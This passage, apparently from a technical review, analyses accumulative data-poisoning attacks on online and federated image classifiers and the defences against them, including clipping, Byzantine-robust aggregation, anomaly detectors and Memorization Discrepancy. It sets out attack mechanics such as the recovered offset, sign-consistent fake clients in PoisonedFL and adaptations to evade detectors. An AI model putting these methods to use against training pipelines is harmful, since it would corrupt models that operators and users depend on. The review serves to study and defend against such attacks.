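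A larger perturbation budget might account for part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues don't give the budget for their main results, but they use 0.064 and 0.1 elsewhere in the paper. The models also differed, since theirs started about three points higher after the same number of epochs.

The drop from the first poisoned batch is harder to explain, because that batch is supposed to preserve accuracy. It lowered accuracy about twice as much as the strongest greedy batch in the original image experiments, which caused a 5.4-point drop. This would make sense if the attacker had weighted sensitivity far more heavily than keeping accuracy. That balance depends on λ, and neither paper gives its value for the image experiments.

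Momentum probably also enlarged the drop, because it carries part of the earlier updates into the trigger update. On CIFAR-10, the step just before the trigger had already lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, so momentum would have moved the model further in that harmful direction whatever the next batch contained. Replacing the trigger with a clean batch would have shown how much of the 25-point drop came from momentum.

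### How far the results extend

All of these results come from small images, and most come from one network. Pang and colleagues also used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, but they discuss those results with the federated experiments, so it is unclear whether that attack altered only the images. Neither paper tests the image attack on large photographs or on data from a working service.

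Another limitation is that Pang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, whereas operators often use smaller rates to update a model that already works. According to the first-order formula, the trigger's damage is proportional to the learning rate, so at 0.01 the same gradients would do about a tenth of the harm. A longer accumulative phase might make up some of the difference.

Neither paper reports what happens to the image-trained models after the trigger. A few clean batches might restore most of the lost accuracy, or the damage might last.

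No independent team appears to have published a replication of the image attack. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they reused the original code. The most relevant later work is *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024). Its attacker also reads the model's current parameters and computes new poison at every update. But it adds images to each batch, and can choose their labels, instead of altering the existing images. It also attacks from the start of training, without trying to keep accuracy up.

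On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, adding 1% poison made training diverge in three of four runs. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to reduce a neural network to random guessing. The original image attack left the model at about 70% accuracy, so it doesn't contradict that claim.

In their experiments, the attack became weaker when the poison had to stay close to real images, as it must in an accumulative attack. It also failed to make training collapse with the Adam optimiser, where the best accuracy was 66.3% with 1% poison and 67.1% without an attack. The image experiments of Pang and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues all used plain gradient descent with momentum, so they may overstate the danger to models trained with Adam.

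Recent evidence on how long poisoning damage lasts is mixed. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), images that an attacker built to produce harmful gradients caused accuracy losses that were still substantial after five epochs. In one test condition, though, accuracy stayed around 86–87% for three epochs and then recovered to about 94–95% in the fourth.

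## What changes when the attacker alters model updates instead of images?

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a client can choose the numbers in the client's update directly, subject only to a limit on the update's size. The attacker doesn't have to look for pixel changes that produce a certain gradient.

### The federated objective

In each round, the server adds up the updates it receives and moves the parameters:

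new parameters = old parameters − β × sum of updates

where β is the learning rate. Let P be the sum of the updates in the trigger round. As before, g_val is the gradient on the validation batch, θ′ denotes the parameters after the accumulative phase, and γ is the largest rise in loss that the attacker allows. The attacker's problem is to

minimise g_val(θ′)ᵀ P

subject to: validation loss at θ′ ≤ validation loss without the attack + γ

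P takes the place of the trigger batch's gradient, and the rest is the same as for images. In each earlier round, the attacker tries to

maximise (sum of altered updates)ᵀ [sum of honest updates + λ∇(g_valᵀ P)]

The first term in the brackets preserves accuracy and the second makes the trigger more harmful. An attacker who alters model updates can send the bracketed direction itself, shortened if necessary to fit the size limit, whereas an image attacker can only approximate it after up to 100 steps of PGD. This is the best case from the two-parameter example, in which every poisoned batch produced exactly the intended gradient.

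The second derivatives can also take less computation. If the attacker has already chosen the trigger update, P is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the model, so the gradient of g_valᵀ P takes one Hessian-vector product, H_val P, instead of two. With a clean trigger, P is itself a gradient, so both products are needed.

An attacker who controls several clients must also avoid sending identical updates, which would look suspicious. Pang and colleagues start each client's update from a random vector and choose the vectors so that they add up to zero. To get a total of 4 from two clients, for example, the attacker could send 7 and −3 instead of 2 and 2.

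### Reversing the trigger

An attacker who can write their own update can easily do harm by computing an honest gradient and flipping its sign. Suppose the validation gradient is (2, 1), the trigger gradient is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product is 3, so by the first-order formula an honest update lowers the validation loss by 0.3, and the reversed update raises it by 0.3. Both updates have the same length, so a limit on size can't block only the reversed one.

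Reversing the trigger also makes the preparation easier. After burn-in, the gradients on two clean batches point in roughly the same direction, and an attacker who uses a clean trigger has to make them point in opposing directions. With a reversed trigger, this alignment already does harm, so the attacker only has to increase it or lengthen the gradients.

In the published algorithm, the attacker starts with the reversed gradient at the burn-in parameters. In each round, they subtract a multiple of the trigger batch's current gradient and cut the result back to the size limit. This updates the trigger as the model changes.

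### How one client can control the total

An attacker may control only a few of the clients in a round. Pang and colleagues get around this with a correction they call the recovered offset:

attacker's updates = intended total − sum of the other clients' updates

Suppose two honest clients send updates of 2 and 3, and the attacker wants the total to be −1. The attacker's client sends −6. This works with any number of honest clients, as long as the attacker knows what they will send.

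In the experiments, each of the 100 images in a batch stood in for one client, and the attacker altered only one client's update. Pang and colleagues point out that with more clients the poisoned share could be arbitrarily close to zero. However, the single malicious update has to cancel all the others, so it would probably be much larger than any of them.

Whether the attack works depends on how the server uses gradient clipping, the standard limit on the size of updates. If an update is longer than a set bound, the server shortens it to that bound without changing its direction. With a bound of 1, for example, the update (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

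In the reported experiments, the server adds the updates first and clips only the total. In the example, a bound of 3 leaves the total of −1 unchanged, even though one client sent −6. If the server instead clips each client's update to 3 before adding, the −6 becomes −3 and the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, which has the same sign as the honest clients' updates.

Pang and colleagues analyse this second arrangement in an appendix. An attacker with M clients can then contribute at most M times the bound, so they need to control a substantial share of the clients. The paper contains no experiments with this arrangement, although it is a common way to clip in federated learning. The results below therefore apply to a server that never checks individual updates, which might be unavoidable if encryption hides them, as it does in some privacy schemes.

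### The fall from 82.09% to 27.66%

The paper's introduction presents this drop as a result for streamed data in general, but according to the accompanying figure's caption, the drop comes from a table of clipping results for the federated experiments.

After the usual 40 epochs of burn-in, the attacker controlled 1,000 updates with λ set to 0.02, while the server clipped each total to a length of 10. Accuracy was still 82.09% after these updates. One honest update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%, so the damage came from the attacker's earlier updates.

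Under the same bound, a poisoned trigger without preparation reduced accuracy to 72.07%. The table shows accuracy after the trigger for different bounds.

| Bound on length | Preparation and clean trigger, λ = 0.02 | Preparation and clean trigger, λ = 0.08 | Poisoned trigger alone, scaled up 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.73% | 11.17% | 10.18% |
| 10 | 27.66% | 21.17% | 72.07% |
| 1 | 69.54% | 61.87% | 83.14% |
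| 0.1 | 80.98% | 76.55% | 83.66% |

Without clipping, the attacker doesn't need an accumulative phase, because one enlarged update reduces the model to random guessing. Clipping greatly weakens this single-update attack, which has almost no effect at a clipping bound of 1. It weakens the accumulative attack less, because that attack spreads its effect over many updates of moderate size.

The paper labels the settings in this table "loss scaling" without defining the term, and the label seems to cover two different quantities. For the poisoned trigger alone, the values run from 1 to 50 and are probably factors that multiply the loss, and therefore the gradient. For the accumulative attack, they are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the same four values Pang and colleagues use to compare settings of λ.

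A bound of 10 was also a mild defence. With λ at 0.01, accuracy after the trigger was 33.84% both with this bound and without clipping, so the bound probably never took effect in that run. The unscaled poisoned trigger gave the same result with a bound of 10 as without clipping, and a slightly different result with a bound of 1, so its length was probably between 1 and 10. This suggests that a bound of 10 would leave most ordinary updates unchanged.

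It isn't clear how much the trigger contributed at the tightest bound, 0.1. The table gives accuracy only after the trigger, and the figure of 82.09% just before the trigger comes from a single run. If the preparation lowered accuracy about as much at this bound as in that run, the trigger lowered it by only about one more point, from roughly 82% to 80.98%.

Pang and colleagues also tried clipping by the l-infinity norm, which limits the largest entry of the update instead of its length. The same numerical bound is much looser under this norm, because with about 11 million parameters, an update whose entries are all at most 1 in absolute value can have a length of up to about 3,300. With λ at 0.02, accuracy after the trigger was 38.37% at an l-infinity bound of 1 and 74.78% at a bound of 0.1.

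### What clipping costs

Tight clipping helps defend against the attack, but it also shortens honest updates and slows training. Pang and colleagues trained models for 40 epochs with clip values between 1 and 0.01 and plotted the slowdown, but did not report the accuracies as numbers.

They treat this as a serious drawback. It may matter less for a model that has already finished burn-in, since it has learned most of what it needs. An operator could train without clipping at first and introduce a tight bound when the model starts to receive updates from outside. The paper doesn't test this. The model would still adapt more slowly to new data, which is a real cost for a service that has to keep up with changes. (Clipping also serves as a baseline defence against poisoned images, where the attacker controls the update only indirectly.)

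### Longer burn-in and poisoned triggers

A longer burn-in phase protected the model from a poisoned trigger used alone, but gave little protection against the accumulative attack. After 100 epochs of burn-in instead of 40, accuracy was about 90%. The table shows accuracy after the trigger with an l-infinity bound of 1.

| Attack | 40 epochs of burn-in | 100 epochs of burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned trigger alone, scaled up 50 times | 42.49% | 89.91% |
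| Preparation, λ = 0.01 | 43.62% | 80.35% |
| Preparation, λ = 0.02 | 38.37% | 25.45% |
| Preparation, λ = 0.05 | 35.02% | 15.53% |
| Preparation, λ = 0.08 | 21.17% | 14.23% |

At the lowest λ, the better-trained model was much harder to damage, but at the other three values it ended up worse off. Pang and colleagues don't discuss this reversal. They also give no standard deviations for these runs, so it is hard to know how reliable any single figure is.

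Another experiment compared clean and poisoned triggers after accumulative phases of different lengths. The figures are again accuracies after the trigger.

| Accumulative updates | Clean, λ = 0.01 | Poisoned, λ = 0.01 | Clean, λ = 0.02 | Poisoned, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.17% | 78.86% | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 100 | 83.52% | 67.00% | 77.69% | 61.92% |
| 200 | 76.96% | 58.12% | 63.02% | 34.36% |
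| 500 | 58.83% | 26.40% | 41.71% | 15.59% |

A poisoned trigger after 200 updates did more damage than a clean one after 500. With a poisoned trigger, 50 updates (a tenth of an epoch) were enough to bring accuracy below 70% at the higher λ.

After 50 updates and a clean trigger, accuracy was higher than the 83.38% measured after burn-in. The model evidently still learned something useful from the altered updates at that stage, so an operator watching accuracy would probably have seen it rise. The damage then grew steadily with the number of updates, which is good evidence that the effects accumulate.

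The MNIST results are harder to interpret. Only 200 accumulative updates followed by the trigger reduced accuracy to 22.49% without clipping and 51.28% with an l-infinity bound of 0.1. Under the same bound, a poisoned trigger alone left accuracy at 98.28%.

It is unclear whether this attacker altered images or updates, because the caption gives a per-pixel perturbation budget of 16/255 and step size of 2/255, and the federated algorithm uses neither. If the attacker altered only images, this would be by far the most damaging image attack in the paper. If they altered updates, the pixel settings may describe how they poisoned the trigger, or may be left over from another experiment.

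### Why defences need a memory

Other researchers had already noticed that small malicious updates can add up in federated learning. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies servers that guard against "Byzantine" participants, who may send anything, by replacing the sum or average of updates with a more cautious rule, such as the median of each entry. These rules limit what an attacker can do in one round, but the attacker can keep a small malicious change within the normal variation between honest gradients and repeat it every round.

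Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can fully prevent this if it treats each round in isolation. For any such rule, there is a simple training problem on which the error never falls below a floor:

remaining error ≥ constant × δσ² / μ

Here δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Noisier honest gradients make malicious updates harder to detect. When the loss is flatter, the same malicious change can move the model further from its best parameters.

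Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Suppose honest gradients vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds a push of 0.3. In one round, the noise hides the push. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the push at 0.3, so the server has a much better chance of detecting it. They prove that training converges when worker momentum is combined with a suitable robust rule. They also propose an improved form of clipping, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments accuracy still dropped significantly when they used it without momentum.

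It isn't obvious how well this would work against accumulative poisoning. A guarantee that training reaches a low loss offers little reassurance about an attacker who deliberately keeps the loss low until the trigger arrives. But worker momentum would weaken the immediate effect of a clean trigger sent by honest clients. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the trigger batch's gradient would make up only a tenth of what those clients send in that round. The rest of its effect would arrive over later rounds, giving an accuracy monitor time to react.

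The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the attacker can switch between clients, the server can't build a reliable history of each one, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that convergence is then impossible in general. They suggest registering all participants in advance. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates the problem in a small simulation with three clients and 3,000 rounds. When the malicious role moved between clients, training with worker momentum drifted towards worse solutions, and stronger attacks caused more drift.

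### PoisonedFL

The accumulative attacker needs to know the honest clients' updates, which is unrealistic in most federated systems. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) shows that an attacker can do lasting damage with much less information. Its attack, PoisonedFL, uses fake clients that see only the model the server sends to every client. The attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses.

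Xie and colleagues found that the malicious updates in earlier attacks partly cancel each other out across rounds. Late in training on MNIST, two of these attacks flipped the sign of more than a third of the entries in their updates from one round to the next. PoisonedFL avoids this by choosing a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter at the start and keeping it for the whole attack. If the signs for three parameters are plus, minus and plus, every fake update raises the first and third and lowers the second. The signs can be random because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it.

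The attacker still has to choose the size of each entry:

1. They take the change in the shared model over the last round and subtract an estimate of their own contribution. This gives a rough picture of the honest updates.
2. They copy the relative sizes of the entries in that estimate, so that the fake updates resemble honest ones.
3. They scale the result in proportion to the model's last overall change.
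4. They check whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, and they reduce the scale by 30%.

The main experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and a tenth of them took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. The table shows the final error rate for some of the defences.

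| Defence | What the server does | No attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all updates | 34.16% | 90.01% |
| Norm Bound | Clips each client's update, then averages | 34.99% | 90.02% |
| Median | Takes the median of each entry | 34.47% | 90.01% |
| FLDetector | Looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time | 34.47% | 90.00% |
| FLAME | Groups similar clients and removes suspicious groups | 37.52% | 80.12% |

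The result for Norm Bound is the most relevant here, because this server clips each client's update separately, which would block the recovered offset. Xie and colleagues set the bound to the average length of the honest updates and trained for 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. Clipping weakens the attack in each round but doesn't change its direction, so the effect can still build up over many rounds. In an idealised case, 10,000 equal steps in the same direction move a model 100 times as far as 10,000 steps of that length in random directions.

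FLDetector keeps a history of each client but still fails, because it looks for inconsistent behaviour and the fake clients are highly consistent. The server therefore needs a history, but it also has to look for the right pattern. Xie and colleagues tried a detector that flags clients whose signs change too rarely. It worked until the attacker began randomly flipping somewhat more than 8% of the signs in each round. The detector then caught none of the fake clients, and the attack still succeeded. Their main tests covered eight defences, but not worker momentum.

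The attack also needs a fair number of fake clients. When there were 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, it still defeated most of the defences on CIFAR-10, but not FLAME or Multi-Krum, which selects updates that lie close to one another. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be harder to carry out where the clients are a few verified institutions, such as banks or hospitals.

PoisonedFL does its damage over many rounds, and Xie and colleagues judge it by the final error rate. It makes no attempt to keep accuracy up, so an accuracy monitor should notice it, and it does not replace the accumulative attack. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues show that an attacker with only a few fake clients and no view of the honest updates could prepare a sudden collapse without lowering accuracy first.

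### Work from 2026

Newer attacks continue to reduce what the attacker needs. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients share a goal but don't communicate with each other, see other clients' updates or know the server's defences. The paper reports that the attack gets past eight defences and outperforms six earlier attacks on six datasets.

*EnCAgg* (2026) proposes grouping clients' updates to defend against poisoning that changes over time. *FedFG* (2026), another defence paper, lists steering a model towards a low-accuracy state over several rounds as a representative attack. It sorts existing defences into robust statistics, comparisons between clients, and validation-based filtering, which generally relies on separate data or a trusted model to evaluate the updates.

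Validation-based filtering would probably let the accumulative updates through, because the attacker designs them to preserve accuracy. But the server could still reject the trigger, the update that causes the collapse, if it tested each combined update on a spare copy of the model and measured the copy's accuracy before adopting the update. This could work even if every client in that round was honest. The model would still be sensitive to similar updates, but the operator would know something was wrong before users were affected.

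## Can a defender spot or repair the poison in time?

A defender can greatly reduce the damage, but no tested defence prevents all of it. Zhu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model that had 86.3% accuracy. After the trigger batch, its accuracy was 50.4% without a defence and between 75.1% and 77.3% with a defence, depending on which of the three they used.

### Anomaly detectors

The obvious approach is to look for images that don't belong in the stream. Pang and colleagues tried four anomaly detectors that other researchers had developed or used to catch adversarial examples. Each detector scores a new image by comparing its features (the numbers a network computes before it picks a class) with those of training images that the model classified correctly.

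- Kernel density measures how close the new image is to stored images. Each stored image adds exp(−d²/σ²) to the score, where d is the distance between the two images' features. Pang and colleagues set σ to 0.01, so a stored image at a distance of 0.01 adds 0.37 and one at 0.03 adds almost nothing.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how the distances to the K nearest stored images are spread. It is −1 divided by the average of log(rᵢ/r_K), where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value suggests an outlier, with many neighbours at similar distances but none close by.
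- Gaussian discriminative analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, assuming the same spread for all classes. An image with a low probability under these distributions counts as an outlier.
- The Gaussian mixture model works the same way but estimates a separate spread for each class.

Accumulative images evaded the detectors better than greedily poisoned ones did. This makes sense, because the attacker wants each poisoned batch to train the model much as the clean batch would have. However, Pang and colleagues only plot the detectors' scores at different perturbation budgets. They don't report how many poisoned images a detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold might still catch many accumulative images.

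### Filters designed for online learning

Wang and colleagues studied simpler filters for linear classifiers, against an attacker who knows the filter's rules. They proved that capping the size of each input gives little protection, because an attacker can still move the classifier quickly towards a chosen target. The slab filter, which did better, uses clean data to find the average example of each class. It then rejects new examples that are too far from their own class's average, measured along the line connecting the two averages.

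Suppose the averages of two classes are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The filter measures distance along the line through these averages, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. An example at (−1, 0) with the first class's label is three units from its average along that line, so the filter may reject it. An example at (2, 3) with the same label is just as far from the average but passes, because it is displaced at right angles to the line. In an accumulative attack, though, the labels are correct and each pixel changes only slightly, so most poisoned images would probably stay within the normal variation of their class.

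Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues combined a slab filter with influence functions in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (2021). An influence function estimates how the loss on chosen examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. After filtering, their method reduces the estimated influence of the remaining examples. They tested it only on two-class linear classifiers, and it somewhat reduced performance on clean data.

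The accumulative attack would be hard for this method to detect during preparation, because the influence function measures a batch's effect on the current loss, and each poisoned batch has little effect on it. But the trigger batch's update raises the validation loss directly, so an influence estimate computed just before that update could flag the batch even if every image in it was clean.

### Memorization Discrepancy

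Zhu and colleagues look for poison by comparing two versions of the model. The attacker computes pixel changes with the gradients of the current model, so those changes should affect the current model more than an older copy. A clean image should produce only the difference that normal training causes.

They define the Memorization Discrepancy of a poisoned image x̂ as

D(f(x̂; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x̂; θₜ))

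where f gives the model's probabilities for each class, θₜ is the current parameters and θₜ₋ₖ is the parameters k epochs earlier. The formula for a clean image is the same with x in place of x̂. D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence: multiply each of the older model's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the current one, then add up the results.

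For example, suppose an older copy of the model gives a clean photograph of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a cat. The current model has improved and gives it 90% and 10%. The discrepancy is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. If an attacker alters the photograph so that the current model gives it a 20% probability of being a dog, while the older copy still gives 70%, the discrepancy is about 0.58.

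The defender doesn't need the original image or need to know when the attack started. But the reasoning fits ordinary adversarial examples better than accumulative poison. An accumulative attacker chooses pixels for the parameter gradient they produce, and the model's output on those images may hardly change. Whether the discrepancy is reliably higher for these images therefore has to be tested.

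Zhu and colleagues measured it for three networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their averages.

| Epochs between copies | ResNet: clean | ResNet: poison | VGG-11: clean | VGG-11: poison | SmallCNN: clean | SmallCNN: poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 1.91 |
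| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 | 1.05 | 3.74 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 | 1.89 | 5.80 |

On ResNet and SmallCNN, poisoned images had a clearly higher average score than clean images at every interval. On VGG-11, they had a lower average at five of the nine intervals tested (4, 12, 16, 20 and 24 epochs), so a defender who used any of these five would tend to suspect clean images. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pattern generally holds across networks and don't discuss these reversals.

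Using an older copy of the model for comparison doesn't always help either. On ResNet, the poisoned average was 5.5 times the clean one with a copy from 28 epochs back, but only 1.7 times with a copy from 36 epochs back, probably because a very early copy's predictions also differ from the current model's on many clean images.

New kinds of legitimate data could also cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues compared clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images with house numbers from SVHN, which the model had not trained on. They found that the discrepancy of poisoned images was more sensitive to the interval, and argue that house numbers are easy to remove because they look different. But operators often keep training a model because new kinds of data arrive, and they would not want to remove that data.

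### The supporting theorem

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the pattern. Call the discrepancy between an image's outputs at two points in training its movement. According to the theorem, there is a period of training in which

movement of poisoned image − movement of clean image ∝ earlier loss − current loss

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and both losses are computed on clean data. As ordinary training lowers the loss, poisoned and clean images should become easier to tell apart.

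The proof assumes most of this by taking as given that, for any one version of the model, the gap between its outputs on a poisoned image and on the clean original is proportional to the highest loss the attacker could cause minus the current loss. If that were true, subtracting the earlier gap from the current one would give the difference between the two losses. Zhu and colleagues argue for this assumption intuitively but don't derive it from the training rule or the attack.

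The proof's next step is also a problem because it replaces the change in the gap between two images with the difference in how far each image moved, which is a different quantity. For example, if outputs are positions on a line, the clean image might move from 0 to 2 and the poisoned one from 1 to −1. The gap between them grows from 1 to 3, but both images have moved by 2, so the difference in movement is zero.

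Finally, the theorem compares an image poisoned for the current model with another version poisoned for the older model, whereas the defence, as defined, gives both models the same image. The theorem is therefore best read as a hypothesis about why the discrepancy might work. Zhu and colleagues did find a roughly proportional relationship from epoch 5 to epoch 40 of one CIFAR-10 run, but not in the first few epochs.

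### Correcting suspicious images

Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC) uses the measure to decide which images to modify before training. For each image in an incoming batch, the program does the following:

1. It computes the discrepancy between the current model and a fixed older copy.
2. If the discrepancy is at or below the threshold P, it leaves the image unchanged.
3. If the discrepancy is higher, it takes a small PGD step that lowers the loss on the image's label, and clips the result to stay within a pixel budget around the image it received.
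4. It repeats the check and the step until the discrepancy falls to the threshold or the steps run out.
5. It trains on the resulting image.

The program looks for a nearby version of the image that better fits the label, so it relies on the labels being correct, as they are in this attack. It doesn't recover the original image, which it has never seen.

Zhu and colleagues compare DSC with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and with adversarial training. Adversarial training usually means training a model on images altered to raise the loss, so that it learns to withstand such changes. Earlier theoretical work showed that the loss caused by this kind of poison can't exceed the worst-case loss under pixel changes of the same size, which adversarial training is meant to keep low. Zhu and colleagues describe their version as a reversed search that corrects every image,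 whether or not it looks suspicious.

The table gives test accuracy in each case. The clean results follow 100 unpoisoned batches.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean data | After the trigger | Single-step drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.4% | 50.4% | 25.3 |
| | Clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% | 4.6 |
| | Adversarial training | 77.2% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| | DSC | 84.7% | 77.3% | 3.8 |
| SVHN | None | 93.4% | 70.4% | 15.4 |
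| | Clipping | 94.5% | 88.3% | 1.4 |
| | Adversarial training | 89.9% | 88.7% | 0.9 |
| | DSC | 94.7% | 88.8% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 55.8% | 32.6% | 10.3 |
| | Clipping | 60.2% | 43.8% | 6.1 |
| | Adversarial training | 49.5% | 44.4% | 3.2 |
| | DSC | 55.0% | 45.4% | 3.2 |

DSC gave the highest accuracy after the trigger on all three datasets. It was also much better than adversarial training on clean data, which is good evidence that correcting only some of the images is worthwhile.

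DSC's advantage over clipping is smaller. On CIFAR-10, DSC was 2.2 points better under attack and 1.5 points worse on clean data. If a point of accuracy matters equally in both cases, DSC is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is above about 40%. On CIFAR-100, where DSC was 1.6 points better under attack and 5.2 points worse on clean data, the chance would have to be above about 76%. But the test may favour clipping, because the simulated stream contained little that was new to the model, so learning slowly did not hurt accuracy.

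DSC also seems to delay the damage more than stop it. In a test of different thresholds on CIFAR-10, accuracy under DSC fell by 0.4, 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1 points over four successive poisoned updates. Zhu and colleagues ended the test there. They acknowledge that every current defence still loses accuracy to the attack.

Some of DSC's gain over adversarial training may come from stopping its search early rather than from using the older copy. Friendly adversarial training, a variant that also stops early but doesn't use Memorization Discrepancy, left the CIFAR-10 model at 76.2% accuracy, about halfway between ordinary adversarial training and DSC.

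### Setting the threshold

The current model gradually moves away from the fixed older copy, so even clean images score higher over time. Zhu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold with each batch:

P = μ + τ × batch number

Both μ and τ are estimated from clean data. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the values are μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, which put the threshold for the tenth batch at 0.7. For CIFAR-100, they are μ = 1.7 and τ = 0.1.

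On CIFAR-10, the threshold doesn't seem to rise as fast as the discrepancy of clean data. The average discrepancy of clean batches rose from 0.29 to 0.81 over the first ten batches, ending above the threshold. Over 50 clean batches, images met the condition for correction 28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. The corrections are small, so they do limited harm to training, but this many false positives would make the measure a poor alarm for individual images.

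A CIFAR-10 test of how often poison goes undetected found that 12.5% of poisoned examples got past a low threshold, 37.5% got past a medium one and 87.5% got past a high one. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images are poisoned, and that the detector flags 62.5% of the poisoned images, as it did at the medium threshold, and 28% of the clean ones. It would flag about 63 poisoned images and 2,772 clean ones.

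Averaging the score over a whole batch should work better, because the attacker alters all 100 images by default and averaging partly cancels out random differences between them. Zhu and colleagues use the discrepancy only to correct individual images and don't test whether it can flag a poisoned batch.

The choice of older copy also matters. For CIFAR-10, they normally used the copy from epoch 20. When they switched to epoch 30 without changing the threshold, accuracy after the trigger fell to 63.6%, compared with 76.8% when they adjusted the threshold. They list the work needed to set the threshold as one of the method's limitations.

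The VGG-11 results are more worrying. The model had trained for 40 epochs before the attack, so the epoch-20 copy was 20 epochs old, and with that gap poisoned images scored slightly lower on average than clean ones. DSC's reported accuracy results are all from ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether the defence would work on VGG-11 at all with this setting.

### Running time and other attack settings

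On CIFAR-10, training on one batch took 0.021 seconds without a defence, 0.025 with clipping, 0.374 with adversarial training and 0.324 with DSC. Training with DSC took about 15 times as long as training without a defence, but at roughly 300 images per second it might still be fast enough for many streams. On SVHN, a batch with DSC took only 0.069 seconds, presumably because fewer images needed correction. Storing the older copy adds little overhead, since many operators already save copies regularly.

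Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't read the current model and computes the poison using an older copy. With DSC in place, accuracy after the trigger was 77.3% when the attacker used the current model, 78.2% with the copy from epoch 30, 78.9% with epoch 20 and 79.7% with epoch 10. The poison probably becomes less effective as the copy gets older. But there are no matching results for an undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to DSC.

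In federated learning, where the server has no images to correct, the discrepancy guides gradient clipping. After 500 poisoned updates, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 69.2% without a defence, 79.0% with ordinary clipping and 79.8% with guided clipping. That last difference is small, and the results cover only the accumulative phase, so they don't show whether guided clipping would reduce the damage from a trigger.

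### An attacker who knows about the detector

An attacker who knows the defence might be able to avoid it. To study this, Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker the same older copy that DSC uses and added a term for Memorization Discrepancy to the attack's objective. A weight β sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the discrepancy low. (This β is not the learning rate.)

| β | Accuracy before the trigger | Accuracy after the trigger | Single-step drop |
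|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.0 |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% | 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% | 5.4 |

The attack becomes much weaker as the constraint tightens, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't easily combine low discrepancy with a strong effect. This is encouraging, but they tested an undefended model, so the result shows how much strength the attack loses but not how much better it evades DSC. The paper doesn't report the discrepancy of the new images, how many of them DSC would have corrected, or the model's accuracy with DSC switched on.

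Those results could change the conclusion. Against DSC, the ordinary attack lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, to 77.3%. If images made with β = 0.2 got past DSC completely, they would lower accuracy by 5.4 points, to 74.9%. Even the most constrained attacker in the table would then do more damage than one who ignored the defence. If β = 0.1 were enough to get past DSC, the drop would be 11.1 points.

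The attack itself may also have been weak. In the published formula, the new term is a direction for the parameter update, like the accuracy and sensitivity terms, and it pushes the model toward lower discrepancy. A more direct attack would compute the discrepancy of each altered image during the PGD search and penalise pixel changes that raise it. The attacker could also search for images that remain harmful after DSC has modified them.

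A defender could make the attack harder to hide by comparing the current model with a randomly chosen older copy at each check. The attacker would then have to keep the discrepancy low for many copies at once. But the defender would have to calibrate a separate threshold for each copy.

### Newer filters

No defence from 2024 to 2026 appears to have been tested on the accumulative attack itself. Research on related attacks suggests that subtle, correctly labelled poison remains a problem. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most training-time defences are still largely ineffective when poisoned samples look statistically normal. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) takes another approach, which is to prove limits on the damage an adaptive attacker can do.

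*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) studies a setting closer to a working system, a malware detector that keeps training on newly collected programs. A filter made of several similar models removed 95.6% of heavily altered samples but also discarded 15.5% of the clean data.

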